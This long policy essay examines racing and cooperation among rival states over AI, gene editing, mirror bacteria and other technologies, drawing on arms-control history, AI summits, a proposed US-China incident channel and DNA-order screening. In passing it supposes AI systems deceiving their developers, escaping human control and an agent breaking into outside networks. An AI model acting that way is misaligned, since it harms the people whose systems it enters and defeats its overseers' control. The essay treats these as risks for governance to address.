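*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history doesn't support this call for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most officials with access to them presumably thought this was wrong, and many people are now glad he did. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The objection is strong for opinions and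 inventions that others can later reject, but much weaker for releasing an organism that spreads by itself, because nobody can call it back.

A vote also does little to restrain a laboratory that is trying to beat its competitors. The laboratory may agree that a step is dangerous but take it anyway, for fear that a rival will take it first.

### What enemies can share

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that a country entering an AI race risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, or helping to cause a loss of human control.

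AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength, which could lead to war. A state that was falling behind might also let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's data centres today, since most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

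Enemies share an interest in avoiding the third danger, because everyone suffers if one of them loses control of a superintelligent system. A state that discovers how to keep such a system under control therefore has a selfish reason to tell its enemies. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

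This argument fails for a government that would rather see everyone perish than see its rival win. Armstrong and colleagues left such extreme enmity out of their model, but the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed it. The comparison with locks is also limited, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably can make it a better weapon. Rivals could more easily share tests that reveal deception, or warnings about failures in training, because these do less to improve the other side's systems.

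Rendall and colleagues also object to the argument that the United States should race ahead and then use its lead to make AI safe. They say it assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States would use the lead to work on safety.

### Competitive pressure in four fields

The pressure to race varies a good deal between technologies. The comparison below relies on rough judgments, especially for molecular manufacturing, which nobody has achieved.

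| Technology | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Military value | Prize for arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Very high | High, across many uses | Possibly enormous, if a lead lasts |
| Gene editing and DNA synthesis | Many laboratories | Low and falling | Limited, since germs can infect the attacker | Patents and new medicines |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | High today | Almost none for a sane government | Almost none |
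| Nanomaterials | Many firms | Moderate | Modest | Ordinary profits |
| Molecular manufacturing | None | Unknown | Potentially very high | Possibly enormous |
| Brain-machine interfaces | A small number of firms and universities | High, because of surgery and trials | Modest so far | A good position in a medical market |

Agreement is easier when entry is expensive, because fewer parties have to join. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that AI has this advantage because its supply chain has several chokepoints and production tends to concentrate in a few firms. But software and data are easy to copy, so the number of capable actors can rise quickly after each advance.

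In genetics, few people stand to gain from a dangerous experiment, but so many could do one that the unilateralist's curse is a greater worry than a race between powers. A company developing brain-machine interfaces might rush a trial to please investors. This would endanger its patients, but each country's regulators can deal with it without a treaty.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States could abandon germ weapons partly because it had nuclear ones. This finding is a serious warning for efforts to restrict AI, and it would also apply to molecular manufacturing if that technology worked. It isn't conclusive, because there are few past cases and the builders rarely feared that the weapon itself would escape their control.

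### Where races have happened

Historians have good evidence of races for the atomic bomb, long-range missiles and the first satellite. Some Manhattan Project scientists and some Soviet biologists working on germ weapons said they had put progress before safety partly because a rival might catch up. An anthrax leak from the Soviet programme killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk.

There is also evidence of racing between AI companies. After the success of ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to accept in its language models. This statement shows that a competitor's product influenced Google's standards, though not how far Google lowered them.

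The evidence of a race between governments to build superintelligence is weaker. A US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and President Trump talks of winning. But Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames the story of such a race almost entirely on people and organisations associated with the United States. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. A secret Chinese programme would leave few public signs, so this evidence doesn't rule one out. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but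 it didn't show that they were cutting corners to beat each other.

A race to develop molecular manufacturing is only assumed. Companies making brain-machine interfaces clearly compete for customers, but that alone doesn't show that they are skipping precautions.

### Signs of an assurance game

Leaders' public calls for everyone to slow down are weak evidence of which game they are in. In both payoff tables, each side gains when the other holds back, so an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would sign the same appeal as one who sincerely preferred joint restraint.

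Private records would be better evidence, because officials writing them have no audience to impress. If a government's secret assessments ranked a joint pause above winning alone, that would point to an assurance game. But such papers usually become public decades too late. If the leading competitor were willing to let rivals see that it was holding back, that would be useful evidence sooner, since a competitor planning to cheat would want to hide its work.

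OpenAI delayed some training after the attack on Hugging Face without first getting a promise from its rivals. That is encouraging, but even a company in a prisoner's dilemma might stop briefly to repair a fault that could ruin it. It would be stronger evidence that competitors can slow down if a company stayed slow after making its repairs, for as long as its rivals did.

The clearest test of whether a rival prefers joint restraint would be its response after one leader had verifiably stopped, perhaps during a monitored pause. A rival with that preference would stop too, even if nobody could punish it for continuing. If the rival instead announced a larger training run the following week, its earlier appeals for caution would be hard to believe.

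## Whether rival states keep agreements on dangerous technologies

Governments have often tried to restrain dangerous technologies together, though none has yet stopped an AI programme to see whether its rival would follow. Before 1945, governments mostly tried to limit how armies fought. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) describes a twelfth-century attempt by the Catholic Church to stop Christians using projectile weapons against one another. The Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas in war, but both sides used it in the First World War. After the atomic bomb, governments began to negotiate over who could have a technology, even in peacetime.

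### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, chaired a committee on how the world might control them. Its advisers, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, rejected a system in which states ran their own nuclear plants and promised not to make bombs. A reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material, leaving only safer work, such as medical research, to individual states. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation,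 whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would alert everyone else without gaining a decisive advantage.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, and said no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

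The Baruch and Gromyko plans put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders, and each order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its atomic bombs, its main advantage, and then wait for the Soviet Union, a closed country, to let inspectors in.

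Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by exchanging concessions in small steps. If each side's full concession is worth 100 to the other, a side that concedes everything first can lose 100 if the other cheats. If the two sides alternate in ten steps, it can lose only about 10, and the cheat loses the remaining concessions. But the concessions of 1946 were hard to divide. The United States could not take back a bomb design once Soviet physicists had seen it, and a country with only three bombs left can still destroy three cities.

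In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Trager attributes the failure to the Soviet Union's refusal to accept strict monitoring and sanctions, which is only part of the reason. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations. A cleverer sequence of steps probably wouldn't have satisfied either government.

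The same dispute could easily arise over AI. China might want the United States to lift its chip export restrictions before Chinese data centres admit inspectors, while the United States might want inspections to come first.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two decades later the superpowers settled for a less ambitious agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It required every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to renounce nuclear weapons and let inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants. In return, these members got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five exempt states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

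The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though they were enemies. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the United States did not want allies who could start a nuclear war on their own.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. However, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built bombs. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

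The treaty is at most part of the reason that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could have built them were already under American or Soviet protection. Trager thinks such security guarantees helped states to accept the treaty. He also notes that some scholars blame the treaty's system of sharing civilian technology for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed. On balance the treaty probably helped, because it gave the superpowers a shared standard to hold their allies to.

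Guarantees can also fail. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up its nuclear weapons. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up a powerful AI programme in return for a promise of protection would surely consider what happened to Ukraine.

Trager's general rule that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful" is too strong, though it fits what happened in 1970, when the five recognised powers gave up very little. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.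 Powerful states can evidently accept limits if their rival accepts the same ones, though both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy took as his model for relinquishment, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused state may have a veto there.

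The Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Soviet scientists worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, in a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. After anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

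Trager argues that the treaty was possible because some powerful countries thought germ weapons less effective than others they had, so they saw less need for monitoring. This explains American behaviour well, since the United States hardly wanted the weapons. But Soviet leaders evidently thought they were worth a great deal of money, so in signing the treaty they were giving up, or pretending to give up, something they valued. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove to them otherwise.

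The treaty may still have done some good. Trager wrote in 2022 that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. A secret programme cannot recruit openly or publish its results, which makes it slower and more expensive. Trager concedes that nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose company secrets without catching cheats. A rule that only discourages germ weapons is worth having when a few states might build them, but it would be much less reassuring against mirror bacteria.

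### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The main CFC-producing countries, in North America, Europe and Japan, were commercial rivals rather than enemies, though the Soviet Union joined too.

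At first the members promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and substitutes improved, they agreed to a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. In 1990 they set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined the agreement soon afterwards.

Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries outside the agreement. This was effective because each country that joined made it more costly for the rest to stay out. As a hypothetical example, if a country saves $50 million a year by staying out but loses $2 million a year from each member's boycott, it will stay out when there are 20 members and join when there are 30.

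The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. Two years later it promised to stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule ensured that cheaper CFCs from abroad would not undercut them. The limits also sped up the search for replacements, so governments did not have to wait for perfect ones. Some early replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those as well.

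Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it bans. UN scientists estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists detected this cheating by sampling the air at distant stations, without needing permission to enter a factory, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

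### What separates success from failure

| Agreement | What rivals were to give up | Replacement | Chance of seeing a cheat | Reward or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | American bombs and the Soviet bomb programme | None | Good, if inspectors were let in | Punishment without a veto | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | An ally's protection, for many members | Fair | Civilian technology; sanctions | Nine nuclear states |
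| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Poor | Very little | Secret Soviet violation for almost twenty years |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs | New chemicals | Good | Trade bans; money for poorer members | Almost complete phase-out |

States seem to keep agreements when they can replace what they give up, when others would notice cheating, and when they would lose something by staying out. This is plausible, but four cases are too few to prove it. If each condition is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them. The Montreal Protocol met all three conditions, so we can't tell from its history which one mattered most, or whether it would have worked without the trade bans.

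The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember a treaty because it worked very well or failed badly. Proposals that no government took seriously leave hardly any record. States also prefer to sign agreements that require little of them, so a good record of compliance may show only that the promises were easy to keep.

With those cautions, mirror bacteria look like a promising subject for a treaty, because states would lose almost nothing by giving them up. The hard part would be detecting a hidden laboratory. Frontier AI looks much less promising, because there is no obvious substitute for its military uses and companies expect to earn far more from it than DuPont earned from CFCs. It may most resemble the ozone case in trade, since countries that controlled the supply of chips could withhold them from states that stayed outside the agreement.

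### Summits and UN bodies

International agreements on AI have so far required states to give up almost nothing. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable systems might cause catastrophic harm. Seoul hosted a second summit in 2024. By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments were talking more about investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another declaration.

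In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) see growing international engagement in the Paris and Delhi meetings, which drew more countries and led to the naming of future hosts. Attendance is an achievement, since states have to meet to reach agreements. But it is much easier to persuade a government to sign a declaration that imposes no duties than one that does.

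The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026, is less encouraging. The Stanford-based project asks an international panel of experts to report every five years. Smith's summary of the findings, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), says that AI governance is fragmented, that governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security, and that they have little consensus on its direction. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper article based on Japanese reporting, the panel also judged that the summit declarations have neither legal force nor any effect as norms. The panel criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and found that the discussions had moved from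 safety towards economic benefits.

The panel is plainly right that the declarations lack legal force, but the claim that they have no effect as norms is harsher than the evidence warrants. The Bletchley meeting led governments to commission the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. Voluntary texts also sometimes lead gradually to binding rules, as the Bonn Guidelines on genetic resources did over eight years, though three years after Bletchley there is little sign of this happening with AI.

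In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two permanent forums, a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in July, when the dialogue held its first meeting, in Geneva. The panel includes experts from Ethiopia, Cabo Verde and South Africa, so countries that distrust assessments from California or London may take its findings seriously. It can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond, and its remit excludes military uses. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

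China has meanwhile proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a policy dialogue in July, describes the summer's meetings as a sign that the two powers are moving apart. The British think tank Chatham House notes that the United States has left several international bodies and agreements, including the World Health Organization, while China strengthens parallel institutions. Smaller countries may then have to choose between two sets of rules, neither of which binds both the United States and China.

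### The American-Chinese dialogue

Talks between the United States and China could achieve more, because their companies build most frontier AI. American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible, but neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping it, and neither had announced any plan to give AI that control.

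After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House said the US and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

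In a speech in New York on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide. None of the measures he listed would limit what either country may build.

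The choice of incidents matters. Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. A government might readily report an accident but would be unlikely to report an attack it had ordered.

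The governments would also have to decide who staffs the channel. Triolo suggested that the technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. The US Treasury Secretary worked on the channel before the summit, although his department does not test AI models. An alert about a failing hospital network would be useless if it waited overnight in the wrong ministry. Sisson thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

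A useful warning would have to include how the system escaped and what it was trying to do, but those details could also reveal how capable the system is and which American or Chinese networks are easy to enter. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Rivals have settled such details before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also agreed to give advance notice of missile tests that went beyond their own territory towards the other country. These events were specific enough for a duty officer to recognise. AI has no incident as unmistakable as a missile launch, so negotiators would need to define incidents with examples and numbers, such as how many outside computers an agent must have entered for an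 incident to count.

Mistrust can stop even a well-designed communication channel from working. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the present relationship allows. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder to discuss.

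### Autonomous weapons

Governments have talked for much longer about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The subject reached the UN in 2013 through a report to its Human Rights Council. Since 2014, governments have discussed it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Trager recalled that in December 2021, after eight years of talks, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

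António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Before a week-long conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though she admitted that it could be seen as disappointing.

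The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of a proposal passing would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In practice, the governments with the most to lose object most often, so a proposal has to be weak enough for the countries it was meant to restrain to accept it.

States that want a stronger treaty can negotiate it in another forum. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in 1997 and soon had a treaty with more than 100 members. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty that binds only the states that choose to join can still make a weapon disreputable, but it does little to restrain the most powerful armies.

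The military value of autonomous weapons is the deeper obstacle to an agreement. A general can launch a thousand autonomous drones without training a thousand pilots. Trager adds that such weapons could make it hard to tell who attacked. He expects some powerful states to refuse a full ban, so he would rather follow the model of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, letting a few states have the weapons and rewarding those states for stopping their spread. He accepts that this could not contain simple drones. It might work for large coordinated swarms because their hardware is harder to build, but their software would still be easy to copy.

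### Unequal benefits and different fears

Copying the nuclear treaty would also offend many of the countries asked to forgo the technology. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. She told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted talk of AI safety. They asked whether rich countries were using safety as a reason to keep a powerful technology from them, and whether this would become another Non-Proliferation Treaty.

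Countries without frontier AI laboratories have some reason to be suspicious of limits on training. Smith reports the AI100 panel's finding that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate frontier development, which makes other countries worry about who will own the technology and who will be able to use it. A limit on training would not directly harm a country without laboratories, but it could preserve the leaders' advantage for decades. The ozone agreement dealt with a similar complaint by giving poorer countries money and more time to comply. No AI agreement yet offers anything comparable, though access to computing or to tested models could serve the same purpose.

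Governments also fear different things. Dwan recalls that Western governments and campaigners at first treated AI mainly as a source of human rights concerns, such as privacy and bias, while many developing countries wanted to discuss how it could speed up their development. A health minister with too few doctors may worry most that AI will never arrive, while an official in Washington may worry that an advanced system will escape human control or that China will get one first. Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about which limits are worth having, so a declaration that satisfies all of them is likely to be vague. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety and risk management deserve discussion, including among countries that were once suspicious.

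### Evidence of real restraint

Several experts told VOA that they would count the November talks between the United States and China as a success if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents and safety practices. That is a reasonable goal for a first meeting, and it could build some confidence. But even regular exchanges would not stop either government from developing the technology as fast as it can.

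A published list of reportable incidents, with a named office on each side and a deadline for giving notice, would be better evidence that the states are serious. It would be better still if a government promptly warned the other side about an accident that side had not yet noticed, even though the warning was embarrassing to give.

Real restraint would require at least one side to give up something it wanted. For example, the two governments could agree on a test for whether AI agents stay within their instructions, and each hold back a commercially valuable model that failed it. The agreement would have to cover military systems too, or the companies' most dangerous work might move there. A pause that a company had already chosen for its own reasons shouldn't count, since the talks would not have caused it.

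The best time to judge whether both governments will keep the agreement would be during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan or tariffs. If they kept their most capable models within the agreed limit through such a crisis, and let each other check, that would be much stronger evidence than anything they have announced so far.

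## Whether compliance can be checked

A government that holds back a dangerous technology will want proof that its rival is doing the same. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check on each other. Inspectors must detect a breach and identify who is responsible early enough for the other side to respond.

Inspectors can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. Soviet officials could not hide the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, for example, but they lied about the cause. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. This showed where the anthrax had come from, but years too late for anyone to act on it. An AI agent that attacks a hospital through rented computers in four countries could be just as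 hard to trace.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

States seldom agree not to arm, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but that the inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy win a war. They therefore consider the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete.

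In their model, state A does the monitoring and state B is tempted to arm. Leaving out a discount for later gains, B can be persuaded to keep the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most A can offer B for complying, which B loses if A finds out. G is what B gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of 10 per cent for λ, 20 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, A must notice at least a third of unfinished efforts to make compliance worthwhile for B. If G were 150, A would have to notice 61 per cent. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less inspection than a complete ban, as B would gain less from a 101st bomb than from a first.

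Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also describe a security requirement, which sets a maximum. Inspection must not reveal so much that A would gain more by attacking B, or by arming against the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the agreement. If A must be able to detect a third of B's efforts to arm, but B becomes dangerously exposed once A can detect a quarter, no agreement will hold, however much money it would save. In this model, the two states could always find a workable deal if inspectors learned only whether B was arming.

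Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most American-Soviet agreements during the Cold War also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

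Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of this arming was due to fear of inspection. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, points out that both sides must want a deal before the details of inspection matter. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

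### What inspectors could see in each field

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that two properties affect how hard an agreement is to check. Inspectors need to see more when a weapon looks like its civilian counterpart. States are less willing to allow this when the technology is used throughout their economy and armed forces, because a visit may then reveal unrelated secrets.

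Nuclear technology has only one of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs, but inspectors who visit it learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military objection in private talks with the Americans. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber and space weapons in a "dead zone" of technologies that have both problems, and they expect military AI to end up there too.

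| Field | What inspectors could look for | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chips, data centres, heavy power use | Small groups of chips, copied weights, new methods |
| Genetics | DNA orders, specialised laboratories, unusual reagents | Ordinary-looking laboratories, work with equipment already in use |
| Brain-machine interfaces | Surgery, clinical trials, manufacturers | Changes to software, secret military trials |
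| Molecular manufacturing | No known signature | Possibly everything |

A large AI training run needs thousands of chips in a building that can use as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph the building, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. But the finished model fits on a few portable drives.

Biological work leaves fewer traces, because dangerous microbes are invisible to the naked eye and a laboratory can grow them in the same incubators used to make vaccines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident. Mirror life might be easier to notice. Few laboratories have reason to buy large amounts of mirror DNA components, so a large order would stand out, although drug researchers do use some mirror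 molecules.

Implants are probably the easiest of the four to monitor. A surgeon has to fit them, a hospital keeps records, and US law requires companies to register many device trials, though not small feasibility studies. It is harder to find out what an implant does after a software update. For molecular manufacturing, nobody can say what an inspector should look for, because nobody knows what the machines, their raw materials or their waste would be like. A treaty could require laboratories to declare research on machines that copy themselves, but checking compliance would depend on the laboratories' honesty or on informers.

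Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how a technology is used when they can't control the technology itself. For example, states could forbid cyberattacks on hospitals without trying to find every program capable of one. But the victim can respond only after the damage is done, so this approach is useless against anything that spreads by itself. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI also depends on what an agreement limits. If it limits all training above a certain size, inspectors don't need to work out which systems are military, although they might still see secrets while measuring the training.

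### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, so those companies can check many customers in one place, without an inspector entering anyone's laboratory. A customer sends a sequence as a text file. The company compares it with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

*How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that many of the large companies already screen orders voluntarily, but others do not. China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers, though its share of sales may be different. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory.

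American law had not done so by the autumn of 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, notes that an executive order told officials to add enforcement to the existing framework and to plan for buyers without federal money. A new policy now covers federally funded science, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress still has to cover everyone else. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* would require screening of both orders and customers, which the bill calls a stopgap while the government develops broader rules. In the spring, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a legislative tracker, listed no action on the bill after its introduction on 29 January.

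The bill would require little of the more careful companies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Commends Senators' New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) says many leading American firms already apply its standards. Britain has issued only guidance so far, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a legal duty. The European Union and New Zealand also have their own efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell in the United States. That seems plausible for companies with American customers, but the rules would give other companies no reason to change.

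Screening can also miss sequences it should catch. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies had issued fixes before the study appeared. The federal standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, so that companies would have to recognise sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to listed ones. Judging what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than finding a match in a database. Eleven days before the change was due, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised.

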